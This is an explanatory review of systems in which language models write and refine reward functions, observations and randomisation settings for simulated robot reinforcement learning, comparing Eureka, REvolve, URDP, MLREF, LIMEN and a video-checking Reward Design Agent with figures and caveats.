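# Language-model agents that run robot reinforcement-learning experiments: reward design, domain randomisation and hyperparameter tuning

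## What has to be engineered before a robot can learn by trial and error?

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. A program tries actions, receives a score for each moment of behaviour, and shifts step by step towards the actions that bring higher scores. Robotics researchers use it to teach legged robots to walk and robot hands to turn objects. They usually train in simulation and then copy the result onto a physical machine. The learning algorithm mostly comes off the shelf, and the work lies around it: somebody has to build the simulated task, write the code that does the scoring, decide which physical properties to vary, tune the settings and judge what comes out. Since 2023 researchers have handed parts of this work to language models. In 2026 language models began to do most of it as agents, which means that they act through tools: they edit code, launch training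 runs and read the logs. (Textbooks on reinforcement learning use "agent" for the learner. Here it always means the language model, and the robot's learned controller is the policy.)

### A four-legged robot that must walk at 2 m/s

The Unitree Go1 is a small four-legged robot with twelve joints. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024), a study of language models that prepare simulated training for real robots, set it the task of moving forward at 2 metres per second on flat ground, about the pace of a slow jog. The researchers chose that speed to balance difficulty and safety.

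The state of a simulated robot includes the position and speed of every part, the forces at the feet and the friction of the floor. The policy receives only part of this state, called the observation. *UniLab* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a training system for simulated robots, includes a set-up for the four-legged Go1 robot whose observation is 49 numbers. They cover the body's rotation rate and its "up" direction, the angle and speed of each joint, the policy's previous action, the commanded velocity and a clock for the gait. The action is twelve numbers, one target angle per joint, which a simple motor controller turns into torque. The policy is a neural network that maps the 49 numbers to the 12, fifty times a second.

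The reward function is code that scores each of those moments. Training does not maximise the score of a single moment, though. It maximises the return, the sum of all later rewards with distant ones shrunk by a discount factor γ:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward one second away (fifty steps) counts for about 60% of its value and a reward five seconds away for about 8%. Training therefore favours actions that bring reward within the next few seconds.

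Training is best started in simulation because the early policy is close to random and the robot falls all the time. Simulation is also faster. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained ANYmal, a larger four-legged robot, by running 4,096 copies of it on one graphics processor. Each copy took 24 steps between policy updates, so every update used 98,304 samples. The 1,500 updates took under 20 minutes and covered roughly 34 days of simulated walking. Running many copies also makes the samples more varied, since consecutive steps of one robot look much alike.

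The usual algorithm for this is PPO (proximal policy optimization). The current policy briefly controls all the robots, and PPO then adjusts the network to make actions that did better than expected more likely. PPO limits how far each update can move the policy. After updating, it discards the data and collects a new batch.

### From simulator code to hardware

Engineers must first build the simulator and the task code. In *mjlab*, an open-source framework for robot learning (Zakka, Liao and colleagues, 2026), the program at each control step passes the action to the motors, advances the physics, checks whether the attempt should end, computes the reward, resets the robots that have finished, issues new commands, applies disturbances such as pushes and assembles the next observation. Engineers have to decide how each of these works. For example, the flat-ground Go1 set-up in UniLab ends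 an attempt when the body tilts by 60 degrees or more, or after 20 seconds. The time limit complicates training because PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the return, and a time-out cuts off future reward in a way the critic cannot predict. Rudin and colleagues found that correcting for this raised the total reward by roughly 10 to 20%, and that popular implementations ignored the problem.

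Engineers must also choose the observations. A simulator provides the robot's exact forward speed, but a real Go1 has to estimate it, so Jia and colleagues give that speed only to the critic, which is not used after training. Rudin and colleagues gave it to their policy, but added noise to the observations at levels based on data from the real robot.

Then somebody writes the reward. It is nearly always a weighted sum of terms, and for the Go1 on flat ground Jia and colleagues use nine:

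| Reward term | Weight |
|---|---|
| Match the commanded linear velocity | 1.0 |
| Match the commanded turning rate | 0.2 |
| Vertical speed of the body | −5.0 |
| Roll and pitch rate | −0.1 |
| Body height away from 0.3 m | −100 |
| Change between successive actions | −0.005 |
| Joints away from the default pose | −0.1 |
| Feet touch the ground in time with the gait clock | 0.24 |
| Swinging foot near its target height | 4.0 |

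Only the first two describe the task, while the rest describe decent walking. The weights are a poor guide to importance because each multiplies a quantity on its own scale. The exact formula also matters. Rudin and colleagues score velocity as exp(−e²/0.25), where e is the gap between commanded and actual speed in metres per second. Under a 2 m/s command, a robot moving at 1.8 m/s earns 85% of the maximum and one at 1.5 m/s earns 37%. A robot standing still earns about a ten-millionth, and its first shuffle forward earns hardly more, so the score gives it almost no signal to learn from. One remedy is a curriculum, a schedule that starts with easy commands and makes them harder as training goes on. The human-designed Go1 configuration in the DrEureka comparison had one.

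The simulated physics also has to be engineered, because no simulator matches a real robot exactly and a policy can come to depend on details that exist only in the simulation. The standard defence is domain randomisation, which gives each simulated robot slightly different physics and trains the policy to cope with all of them, in the hope that the real robot falls somewhere inside the range. Rudin and colleagues drew each robot's friction coefficient from between 0.5 and 1.25 and pushed the robots every ten seconds. *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), from the humanoid maker Figure, describes the same method, with one policy controlling thousands of simulated robots that each have their own physical parameters. The engineer has to choose which parameters to vary and by how much. The policy will be brittle if the range is too narrow, but widening it too far can make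 the task impossible to learn.

The learning algorithm has hyperparameters, which are settings it does not learn, such as the learning rate, the discount factor and the number of samples per update. A small change in one of these can sharply reduce performance. Rudin and colleagues found that PPO struggled on their task when each robot contributed fewer than about 25 consecutive steps (half a second of motion) to each update, regardless of how many robots ran in parallel.

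Evaluation needs a separate measure, the task metric. For the Go1, Ma and colleagues marked out a 5-metre track in the lab and recorded forward speed and distance covered. They trained each configuration with three seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices), because two runs with otherwise identical settings can produce different policies.

The last stage is transfer to hardware, and problems there often send people back to an earlier stage. ANYmal's policy relied on measurements of the terrain's height. Rudin and colleagues added random errors of up to 10 cm to these measurements during training, but the map that the real robot built from its laser scans was still poor enough to make the policy less robust than in simulation. The problem appeared mainly at high speed, so they capped the commanded speed at 0.6 m/s.

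### One change disturbs the rest

In practice, these stages affect each other. When Jia and colleagues move the Go1 from flat to rough ground, they increase the reward from 9 terms to 22, remove the gait clock from the observation, drop the rule that ends an attempt when the robot tips over, and widen the random scaling of the motor controller's gains from 0.9–1.1 to 0.5–2.0. The 2 m/s task would also require changes to their flat-ground set-up, which never commands more than 1 m/s forward.

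The reward also affects whether a policy trained in simulation works on the real robot. In *DrEureka*, a policy trained without domain randomisation moved at 0 m/s on the real Go1 when the language model that wrote its reward had no safety instructions. When the model was told to write a reward for keeping the robot steady and its movements smooth, the resulting policy reached 1.21 m/s, still without randomisation. Randomising the physics during training with this second reward raised the best policy's speed to 1.83 m/s. This suggests that much of what looks like a simulator problem is a reward problem, though the evidence comes from one robot and one task.

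How well a reward function works also depends on the hyperparameters. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues tested 5,196 reward functions in a simple grid world where a simulated creature must drink before it can eat. They ranked the functions by how well the resulting policies did on the true task, then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07, and some rewards that failed under one setting were among the good ones under the other. A grid world is much simpler than a walking robot, and this is a large change in the discount factor, but the result is evidence against the habit of settling the reward first and tuning everything else afterwards. Booth and colleagues suggest searching over rewards and hyperparameters together.

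### The reward design problem

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *EUREKA*, the best-known system in which a language model writes rewards, state the task formally. Let M be the environment, A the learning algorithm, R a reward function and F the task metric. Training with R yields a policy, A(M, R), and F gives that policy a score. The reward design problem is to find

R* = arg max F(A(M, R)), over all reward functions R.

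Evaluating this expression once requires a full training run, or several if the designer wants to average over seeds. Ma and colleagues extend the problem to real robots in *DrEureka*. There, the designer must find the randomised physics as well as the reward, and F applies to behaviour in the real world, which nobody can measure during training.

R and F are often confused. R scores every moment of an attempt so that the robot can learn, while F scores the finished policy. For the Go1, F might be whether the robot covers the 5-metre track at 2 m/s without falling. If F were used directly as the reward, nearly every early attempt would score zero and the algorithm would have nothing to learn from, which is why R has nine terms.

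The formula also assumes that F is given. In *EUREKA*'s 29 tasks, F came with the benchmark. For a new task, somebody has to supply it, and a careless F can fail in the same way as a careless R. Rudin and colleagues saw policies that crossed the terrain while dragging a leg or holding the body at an odd height. Such policies would pass a metric that measures only speed. Scoring well on a measure without doing what it was meant to capture is known as reward hacking. DeepMind (2020) attributes this behaviour to a misspecified task rather than a fault in the learning algorithm, which optimised the score it was given.

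People today mostly design reward functions by trial and error. In a small survey of 24 practitioners by Booth and colleagues, 92% had designed their most recent reward function this way. In *EUREKA*, Ma and colleagues cite the same survey as finding that 89% called their own rewards suboptimal. The survey's own tally is a little lower, at 83%, because 4 of the 24 reported no suboptimal behaviour after training.

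Booth and colleagues also ran an experiment alongside the survey, and its results are more worrying. They gave 30 people with reinforcement-learning experience, most of them graduate students, an hour with the grid world, where the goal was to spend as much time as possible not hungry. More than half (53%) submitted reward functions that failed to encode that goal in at least some layouts of the grid. The typical mistake was to rate how good each situation was and forget that rewards add up. One participant gave a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, reasoning that this was better than being both, but the best policy under that reward was to stand at the water and drink forever.

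### Why hand this to a language model?

Nearly everything in the list above, including the task, the reward, the randomisation ranges and the hyperparameters, is code or configuration files that a computer can run, reporting what happened. Zakka and colleagues note that coding agents can check their own edits to mjlab against its type checks and test suite, and that agents wrote several recent contributions to it from end to end. Training runs give further feedback. A wrong observation size crashes the run at once, a hopeless reward shows up in a short run, and a video of a rollout (one recorded attempt by the policy) can reveal a limp that the total score does not show.

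That feedback is slow and noisy, and it can mislead. HARBOR, an agent system built to run the whole simulation workflow (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), needed four hours to find a reward for stacking cubes when it had no earlier experience to draw on. The human-designed Go1 configuration averaged 1.32 m/s on the real robot, with a standard deviation of 0.44 m/s. Li and colleagues also trained policies to lift a box in two simulators. Both policies succeeded every time in simulation, but on the physical robot one succeeded in 8 of 10 trials and the other in 2 of 10.

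How much a language model can do about this depends on whether a person, a fixed program or the model itself decides the next step. With a single model call, a person asks for a reward function, gets code back and does everything else by hand. A fixed search loop puts that call in a program that repeats the same steps. Eureka has the model write 16 reward functions, trains a policy with each and feeds the results back to the model. It always runs five rounds. An agent chooses its next step from what it has seen. In HARBOR, people still define the stages and the checks between them, but the agent reads the failures, picks what to change and turns to the user when it runs out of attempts. This freedom matters because the stages interfere with one another, and a loop that can only rewrite the reward cannot fix a fault in the observations or the friction range.

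## How does a language model write and improve a reward function?

Language models are poor at choosing motor commands because their training text contains few of them, but they can describe in detail how a motion should look. A model can use that knowledge to write a reward function, and an optimiser can then find the motor commands.

### Templates first, then free code

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, called GPT-4 twice for each instruction. The first call filled in a template that described the motion. The second turned the description into calls to reward terms that the researchers had written beforehand. Every reward had the same form:

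R = −Σ wᵢ · n(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ))

Here rᵢ measures how far the robot, in state s and taking action a, is from a target ψᵢ, such as a desired body height. The function n turns that gap into a penalty, and wᵢ is the penalty's weight. The model could choose only the terms, targets and weights.

Having the model write a description before writing the reward helped. When it had to write the reward for opening a drawer directly, it often rewarded an open drawer but not moving the hand to the handle. The full system reliably handled 90% of 17 tasks on a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated robot hand, against 50% for a baseline in which the model called ready-made skills. Yu and colleagues used model predictive control rather than training policies. At every step, a planner simulates a short stretch ahead and picks the best actions under the current reward. This gives results at once, and a user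 taught the four-legged robot to stand up and moonwalk with four successive instructions. However, somebody has to write a new template for every type of robot, and the model cannot express anything that the template's fixed terms leave out.

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) let GPT-4 write reward code freely, without templates. The model received a compact description of the environment in the style of Python classes, a one-sentence goal and some helper functions. The system ran the code and returned any error messages to the model, which cut the share of faulty rewards from 10% to almost zero. It then used reinforcement learning to train a policy with the generated reward. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, the generated rewards performed about as well as expert-written ones or better, even though Xie and colleagues had tuned the learning algorithm's hyperparameters for the experts'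 rewards.

In Text2Reward, a user watched a video of a rollout after training and typed a comment, which the model used to revise its reward code. On a cube-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100% when the model had been given an expert reward for another task as an example for its first draft. Drafts written without such an example improved much less, so comments seem to help more when the first draft is already decent.

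### Eureka step by step

Eureka replaced the person's comments with training statistics, and the single draft with a batch. It works like this:

1. A script extracts the part of the simulator's source code that computes the observations. GPT-4 receives this code, a short task description and some general tips, but not the existing reward. One tip tells it to return every reward term separately as well as the total.
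2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions independently of each other. Some crash, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran.
3. Eureka trains one policy with each reward that runs and scores it with the task metric.
4. For the best of the 16, the program writes a summary that Ma and colleagues call reward reflection. It lists the value of each reward term and of the task metric at about ten points during training, with the maximum, mean and minimum.
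5. GPT-4 receives the best reward, the summary and advice on reading it, and writes 16 new versions. The advice is practical: if a term barely changes during training, rescale it, rewrite it or drop it; if success stays near zero, start again.

The search stops after five rounds. Ma and colleagues ran it five times from scratch on each task and kept the best reward. With 16 candidate rewards per round, one task required up to 16 × 5 × 5 = 400 training runs, and all 29 tasks required up to 11,600. Each search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors. This many runs would be impractical without simulators that run thousands of robots at once.

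In each new round, the model sees only the best reward function from the previous round and its summary, even if an earlier round produced a better one. Eureka saves the best reward function from all rounds as its final answer, but one bad round can still leave the next round with a worse starting point.

Ma and colleagues illustrate the editing with a simulated robot hand that must turn an object to a target orientation. Stripped down, the first draft reads:

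```python
rotation_reward = exp(-20 * rotation_error)
distance_reward = distance_to_nearest_fingertip
total_reward = rotation_reward + distance_reward
```

GPT-4 made three kinds of edit to it:

| Kind of edit | Draft | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| A constant | exp(−20 × rotation error) | exp(−30 × rotation error) |
| A functional form | distance | exp(−10 × distance), kept between 0 and 1 |
| A new term | none | penalty on the object's spin |

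The first edit makes the reward fall off faster, so the hand has to get closer to the target to get the same reward. The second fixes a mistake in the draft, which rewarded the hand for keeping its fingers away from the object. The third edit contains a mistake. Its penalty is exp(−5 × (spin − 0.5)) when the spin exceeds 0.5 and zero otherwise, so the penalty shrinks as the object spins faster, from close to 1 just above the threshold to 0.08 at a spin of 1.

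GPT-4 made the same mistake in another search on this task. Ma and colleagues print the training summary for that search. The reward had a single term, for rotation. This term rose to about 0.3 early in training and stayed there while the number of consecutive successes climbed steadily to 9.29. Under the prompt's advice, GPT-4 should have changed the flat term. It instead called the term mostly adequate and added the faulty penalty, and the score rose to 10.43.

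The penalty may have had no effect, because the new score came from the best of a fresh batch of rewards, each trained only once. When Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, retrained a Eureka reward for this task with five seeds, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.17, about twice the gain attributed to the penalty. Eureka can find rewards that work without the model correctly understanding why they work, so the model's explanation for an edit is not evidence that the edit helped.

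The feedback loop improves the rewards. When the model received only the task metric, without the term-by-term summary, the average normalised score on nine tasks fell by 28.6%. Sampling 32 rewards at once also did worse than sampling two rounds of 16.

### How strong were the original results?

Ma and colleagues used a GPT-4 version from March 2023, so the results are best treated as historical. They tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with 10 robot bodies. Nine tasks came with the Isaac Gym simulator and ranged from balancing a pole to making a humanoid run, while the other 20 involved a pair of robot hands. Eureka's rewards outperformed expert-written ones on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%.

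The 83% corresponds to 24 of the 29 tasks, and it appears to include ties: the detailed results put Eureka at or above the human level on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and on 15 of the other 20. The normalised score is

(Eureka − sparse) / |human − sparse|

where "sparse" is the result of training directly on the task metric. A score of 1 means parity with the human reward. A few scores were enormous (one reward for opening a cabinet reached 11.98), so Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging. That was sensible, because one cabinet could otherwise have carried the average, but the lower limit also hides how bad the worst failures were.

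Eureka chose the winner of every round using the task metric, which people had written for the benchmarks. For the cabinet, the metric is one line of code that checks whether the door has opened past 0.39. Writing such a line takes far less work than writing a reward, but a robot that opens the door in an ugly or damaging way will also pass. In places the metric may also have had to make up for faulty instructions. Eureka received the official description of DoorOpenInward word for word, and it gives the task as closing an open door, while the metric counts a success when the measured handle distance is more than 0.5.

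The hyperparameters favoured the human-written rewards, because Ma and colleagues used settings that the benchmark's developers had tuned for those rewards. Booth and colleagues showed that changing the hyperparameters can change how rewards rank, so Eureka might have won by more if the settings had been tuned for its own rewards.

The scoring may have favoured Eureka. Each reported score is the highest value among ten checkpoints of a training run, averaged over five runs. Ma and colleagues scored every method this way, but taking the maximum tends to raise the score more when the learning curve is jagged, and they note that Eureka's curves were less smooth than those from human-written rewards. The size of any such bias is unknown.

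The "expert" human rewards were the ones shipped with the benchmarks, and some were weak. For pouring from a kettle, the human reward led to success in 11% of attempts. When Ma and colleagues started Eureka from that reward, one round of revision raised the figure to 91%. They suggest that people are good at knowing which variables matter but worse at combining them into a formula, and this case fits that explanation well. Because some of the benchmark rewards were weak, beating them is easier than beating an engineer who has a week to spend on the task.

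Eureka did less well in a later rerun by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), reported in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*. They used the language model DeepSeek-V3 and roughly 80 training runs per task. On the 20 two-handed tasks, Eureka averaged a success rate of 0.466, against 0.459 for the human rewards. On the Isaac Gym tasks, it still scored 1.607 times the human level. Its advantage evidently depends on the model, the number of training runs and the kind of task. All of these results come from simulation, and a reward that succeeds there can leave a real Go1 standing still.

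### Did the model already know the answers?

A language model trained on a benchmark's code might reproduce the benchmark's reward. Ma and colleagues argue that this was unlikely, because both benchmarks came out around or after September 2021, when GPT-4's training data ends. They also found that Eureka's rewards mostly correlated weakly with the human ones, and that the correlation fell as the tasks got harder. The cabinet reward that scored 11.98 was not a copy, since its correlation with the human reward was −0.30.

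The date argument was reasonable in 2023, although researchers had already used tasks such as the running humanoid in other simulators for years. It no longer works for a 2026 model, because the benchmarks have been public for about five years and the Eureka paper prints many of the winning rewards. Liu and colleagues tested their 2026 system on 17 tasks from the same two benchmarks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model from that year, so prior exposure is quite possible. The correlation test could still be useful, but researchers would have to repeat it for each new model and compare against Eureka's published rewards as well as the human ones.

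Exposure alone does not solve the tasks. When Liu and colleagues reran Eureka with the 2026 model, its block-stacking reward led to success only 11.6% of the time. A cleaner approach is to make recall harder. Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) did this in *REvolve* by giving the environment's variables unfamiliar names and not telling the model which simulator they were using.

Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, designed new tasks and asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write both the observations and the reward. One task required a simulated Go1 robot to stay in place while being shoved. Thirty independent drafts averaged 21.5% success, while a search that revised its drafts after training reached 55%. On a second task, in which a robot arm had to follow a moving target, the figures were 10.9% and 67%. Comparing the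 drafts' average with the search's best result exaggerates the gap, but even the best of the 30 drafts fell far short of the search on both tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, most of the success still came from training policies and revising the code.

### Letting people choose the winner

Hazra and colleagues object to Eureka's dependence on a task metric, arguing that an engineer who could write a good metric for the behaviour could write a good reward just as easily. The objection is fair for tasks like driving a car well, which people recognise but struggle to define, though it is too strong for opening a cabinet, where the metric is one line of code.

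In the REvolve system, human evaluators watch pairs of video clips lasting 30 to 40 seconds, choose the better one and tick boxes for what was good or needs work. The Elo formula, devised for ranking chess players, converts their choices into a score for each reward function. GPT-4 receives the ticked comments when it writes the next version.

REvolve also searches differently from Eureka, which keeps only the best reward from each round and so can settle too early on one idea. REvolve divides its rewards into 13 separate groups and keeps a new reward if it scores at least its group's average. On average, GPT-4 creates half of the new rewards by modifying one term of an existing reward (mutation) and half by combining the best terms of two rewards (crossover). Rewards occasionally move between groups.

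Hazra and colleagues tested both systems with human feedback and with an automatic metric, on simulated driving, humanoid running and opening a door with a robot hand. New evaluators then ranked the best policies:

| Elo score | Driving | Humanoid | Hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| REvolve, human feedback | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve, automatic | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka, human feedback | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
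| Eureka, automatic | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

For the humanoid, human feedback made more difference than the broader search, adding 123 points to Eureka and 72 to REvolve. In driving, the broader search mattered more. Some of the gaps are small, and Hazra and colleagues had only two seeds. Under the standard Elo formula, the 29-point gap on the humanoid between REvolve and Eureka with human feedback would mean that the higher-rated method wins about 54% of comparisons.

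REvolve needed considerable human labour. Ten evaluators each compared 20 pairs per generation, for a total of 1,400 comparisons over seven generations. The computing took even longer, at 24 to 50 hours per generation on 16 A100s, so a search lasted one to two weeks. Even so, REvolve and Eureka have become standard points of comparison, and HARBOR compares its agent with both.

### Taking the numbers away from the model

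Yang and colleagues found that 23% of Eureka's revisions on the Isaac Gym tasks made the results worse. In three quarters of these regressions, the model had kept the same reward terms and changed only the numbers. Sometimes it switched between the same few sets of weights until the budget ran out.

Their system, URDP, splits the work. The language model proposes the terms, and Bayesian optimisation sets the weights. This is a standard numerical method that fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the weights most worth trying next. Each trial is still a full training run, so URDP first tries to avoid pointless ones. It samples several rewards and gives every term an uncertainty score:

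U(term) = 1 − (share of the samples that contain nearly the same term)

A term that appears in every sample scores 0, and one that appears once in ten samples scores 0.9. URDP discards rewards that only repeat the terms of another and spends more tuning runs on those with rare terms. Yang and colleagues found that many rare terms were useful ideas missing from the human-written rewards, and that removing them made the policies worse, though a rare term might also be a mistake.

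URDP needed 52.4% as many training runs as Eureka to reach its best result. With equal budgets, it achieved a success rate of 0.675 on the two-handed tasks, against Eureka's 0.466. The most informative test kept the two-level structure but had the language model choose the weights instead of the optimiser. Performance dropped, which suggests that the gain comes partly from the optimiser itself and not only from separating the two jobs.

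R* (2025) makes a similar split. Liu and colleagues say it recombines parts of reward functions using their syntax trees, which represent the code's nested structure, and then tunes the parameters from preferences.

### Keeping the parts that worked

Eureka rewrites the whole reward function each time, so a good term can disappear along with a bad one. MLREF, which Liu and colleagues published in August 2026, addresses this by keeping a pool of named terms, each with a written specification. In each round, the language model can add, delete, modify or rewrite individual terms, and the program builds a reward as a weighted sum of some of them. If every new version scores well below the best so far, MLREF returns to the previous pool, which prevents the steady decline over successive rounds that can happen with Eureka.

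The weights combine the language model's assessment with a statistic that measures how closely each term's value tracked the task metric during training. The statistic needs no extra runs, but it can mislead. In the robot-hand example above, the only reward term was flat for most of the run while successes kept rising. That term would have looked unimportant, although all the learning depended on it.

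Liu and colleagues report that MLREF beat the best competing method by an average of 25.2% on seven tasks that they group as locomotion and 6.6% on ten manipulation tasks. The results for individual tasks are much more mixed, with MLREF coming first on four of the seven and only two of the ten. The original Eureka method, rerun with the same 2026 model, came first on five of the ten manipulation tasks. In the locomotion group, most of MLREF's lead over Eureka probably comes from opening the cabinet, where MLREF succeeded 99.7% of the time and Eureka 39.7%. On the other six locomotion tasks, the two were close or split the wins. Unlike Ma and colleagues, Liu and colleagues did not limit extreme scores before averaging.

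Changing the language model made a bigger difference than removing any part of MLREF. Average performance on three test tasks fell to 40.9% of the full system's with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and to 73.2% without the pool. Most of the GPT-4o loss came from opening a bottle, where success dropped from 98.7% to 4.1%. These results make it hard to say how much of the progress since 2023 comes from better search methods, but better models account for a good deal of it.

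### Evolving the observations as well

Every system so far takes the policy's observations as given. If the policy cannot see what it needs, or receives it in a form that is hard to learn from, a better reward will not help. Jaswal and colleagues therefore search for a pair (φ, R), where φ is a program that turns the simulator's state into observations and R is the reward. With the notation from the reward design problem, the goal becomes

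maximise F(A(M, φ, R)) over all programs φ and R.

LIMEN generates 30 pairs, each a set of observations and a reward function, one after another. It trains policies with three seeds for each pair that passes its checks. To keep the search varied, it sorts the pairs into a grid by the number of observations and the complexity of the reward code, and keeps the best pair in each cell. A search cost about $3 to $11 in language-model fees and, for the robot tasks, took six to seven hours of computing.

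Jaswal and colleagues compared this with searches that could change only the observations or only the reward. In a grid world where one object had to go next to another, searching over rewards reached 19% success, while searching over observations or over both reached 99%. The standard observation was a small patch of grid cells that did not directly include how the objects were related. In a harder grid world with several rooms, the reward-only search reached 1% and the joint search 85%. On the robot arm, by contrast, changing only the observations left success at 0%, because the policy still had almost no signal to learn from.

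The joint search was the only one that never failed completely, but on the robot arm it reached only 45%, while the reward-only search reached 70%. Jaswal and colleagues blame the model's tendency to include too much in the observations, which had 174 features even in the easiest grid world. An engineer who already has sound observations may do better to keep them and use the whole budget to search for a reward.

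These searches are also noisy. The pair that scored 45% had won the search with an average of 67% over three seeds, and its score fell when Jaswal and colleagues retrained it with ten. A search that picks the highest of many noisy scores tends to pick one that is high partly by chance. Eureka retrains its final reward with five seeds, so its reported results avoid much of this error, but during the search it chooses each parent based on a single run.

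## How can the system tell that a robot reached the goal in the wrong way?

In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated humanoid the task of walking up to a package, standing behind it, keeping contact and pushing it gently to a target about two metres away. Policies trained with rewards from Eureka and from the benchmark's human designers kicked or threw the package instead. The task metric can still count a throw as a success, because it only checks whether the package is within 10 cm of the target horizontally. It ignores height and speed, so a package flying over the target would also pass. The package is also easy to throw, because the constants in the task code make it an 80 cm cube that weighs about 2.6 kg.

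This is reward hacking by a policy, and it is hard to detect because the behaviour satisfies the task metric as well as the reward. Eureka cannot detect it because its language model receives only numbers. The metric is 1 and the distance term improves for both a push and a throw. A term for hand contact would distinguish the two, but only if the model had already written one.

### Scoring the video subtask by subtask

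The Reward Design Agent, which Lee and colleagues developed at Meta, keeps Eureka's basic loop and adds a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) to examine the rollouts. GPT-5 does both the writing and the watching:

1. GPT-5 receives the instruction, the simulator code with its success condition and a picture of the scene. It splits the instruction into subtasks, seven of them for the package.
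2. It writes four reward functions for a tabletop task or eight for a humanoid task. Each is a weighted sum of terms that follow the subtasks, with a large bonus for success.
3. The program trains a policy with each reward and records three rollouts per policy.
4. For each rollout, GPT-5 receives 20 images, the reward code and the value of every term over time. It describes what the robot does in each subtask, scores the subtask 0, 0.5 or 1 and gives its reasons.
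5. The program averages the scores over subtasks and rollouts and keeps the reward with the highest average. GPT-5 summarises the failures that recur.
6. GPT-5 may reword one subtask, and then writes new reward functions aimed at those failures.

The search runs for five rounds and selects winners by the model's own scores instead of the task metric. GPT-5 still sees the benchmark's success check and bases the bonus on it. A full search on an A100 GPU takes 20 to 40 hours for a tabletop task and 240 to 360 hours for a humanoid one. The humanoid search takes longer mostly because its simulator cannot run on the GPU.

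### The robot that pushed with its chest

In one round of the package task, the robot crouched, leaned its upper body against the box and shoved it towards the target. GPT-5 scored the third subtask, placing both hands on the rear face, at 0.5. It cited the images and the hand-contact term, which was only 0.14 at step 35 and 0.25 at step 40. It concluded that the rewards for moving the box had outweighed the reward for using the hands.

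GPT-5 then reworded the subtask to require both palms flat on the box throughout the push, and changed the reward to match:

```python
both_hands = min(left_contact, right_contact)
forward_reward = forward_reward * both_hands
progress_reward = progress_reward * both_hands
```

Taking the minimum of the two hands' scores prevents a well-placed left hand from making up for a missing right one. Because this minimum is multiplied by the reward for moving the box, the robot earns almost nothing for moving it unless both hands are in place. Raising the weight of the contact term would have been less effective, because a policy could still have sacrificed contact for speed.

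However, the new code computes "contact" from how close each hand is to the centre of the box's rear face, without measuring touch. A robot could therefore hold its hands near that point and still push with its chest, which only another look at the video would reveal.

Video can also show a symptom without its cause. In the same rollout, the box stopped just short of the target, and the robot stayed pressed against it until time ran out. GPT-5 noted that the box had missed the 10 cm threshold but did not explain why. The first-draft reward that Lee and colleagues print for this task suggests a possible cause. It gives a one-off bonus of 8 for success, and success ends the attempt. With their discount factor of 0.98, a steady reward of 0.16 per step is worth just as much (0.16 / 0.02 = 8), and a robot that waits behind a box just outside the threshold receives roughly 0.3 per step. Under that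 reward, the policy does better by waiting than by finishing the task.

GPT-5 did find a similar problem in a task where a robot arm must plug in a charger. The arm hovered in front of the socket, and GPT-5 worked out that the reward had levelled off there, so pushing further earned little extra reward. GPT-5 then added a reward term that rises steeply over the last centimetre.

### How much does watching help?

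Lee and colleagues tested the system on 12 tabletop tasks from the ManiSkill benchmark and four humanoid tasks from HumanoidBench. "Alignment" is how well videos of the final policy match the instruction, rated from 0 to 1. "Success" is determined by the benchmark's own check.

| Reward from | Tabletop alignment | Tabletop success | Humanoid alignment | Humanoid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
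| Eureka, also with GPT-5 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| Human designers | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The tabletop tasks usually have only one sensible way to reach the goal, and the Reward Design Agent and Eureka did about equally well on them. Only the Reward Design Agent solved the charger task. That task can add up to 0.08 to an average over twelve tasks, which is more than the Reward Design Agent's lead in average success, so Eureka probably did slightly better on the other eleven. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their success rate is below Eureka's on some tasks and base their argument for the Reward Design Agent on alignment.

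The difference is large on the humanoid tasks, which leave more room for doing things the wrong way. On the package task, success reached 100% early in the search, when alignment was still 0.30. A search guided by the task metric would have had nothing left to improve at that point, but alignment rose to 0.68 by the final round, compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

Lee and colleagues tested which parts of the system mattered by adding one component at a time to Eureka, using only the charger and package tasks. Eureka scored 0.31 for alignment and 0.50 for success. Starting each round from the best earlier policy raised these scores to 0.35 and 0.55. Adding the video analysis raised them to 0.82 and 0.83, and splitting the task into subtasks, which completed the system, raised them to 0.84 and 1.0. Most of the gain therefore came from the video analysis, at least on these two tasks, where Eureka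 was known to do badly. The number of candidate rewards also mattered, since the full system scored only 0.46 and 0.20 with one candidate per round instead of eight.

The alignment ratings deserve some caution. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-5 to produce them, so that the grader would be separate from the system under test. But both models come from OpenAI and may make similar errors, and the paper reports no comparison with human ratings. The comparison with Eureka is also somewhat uneven, because the other system spent five rounds improving its score with a vision-language model and Eureka did not. Each task has 60 ratings, but they come from only three training runs. The scale is also unclear, because Lee and colleagues say they divided a rating of 1 to 5 by 5, which cannot give less than 0.2, yet they report 0.08 for the human-written package reward. None of the policies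 ran on a physical robot.

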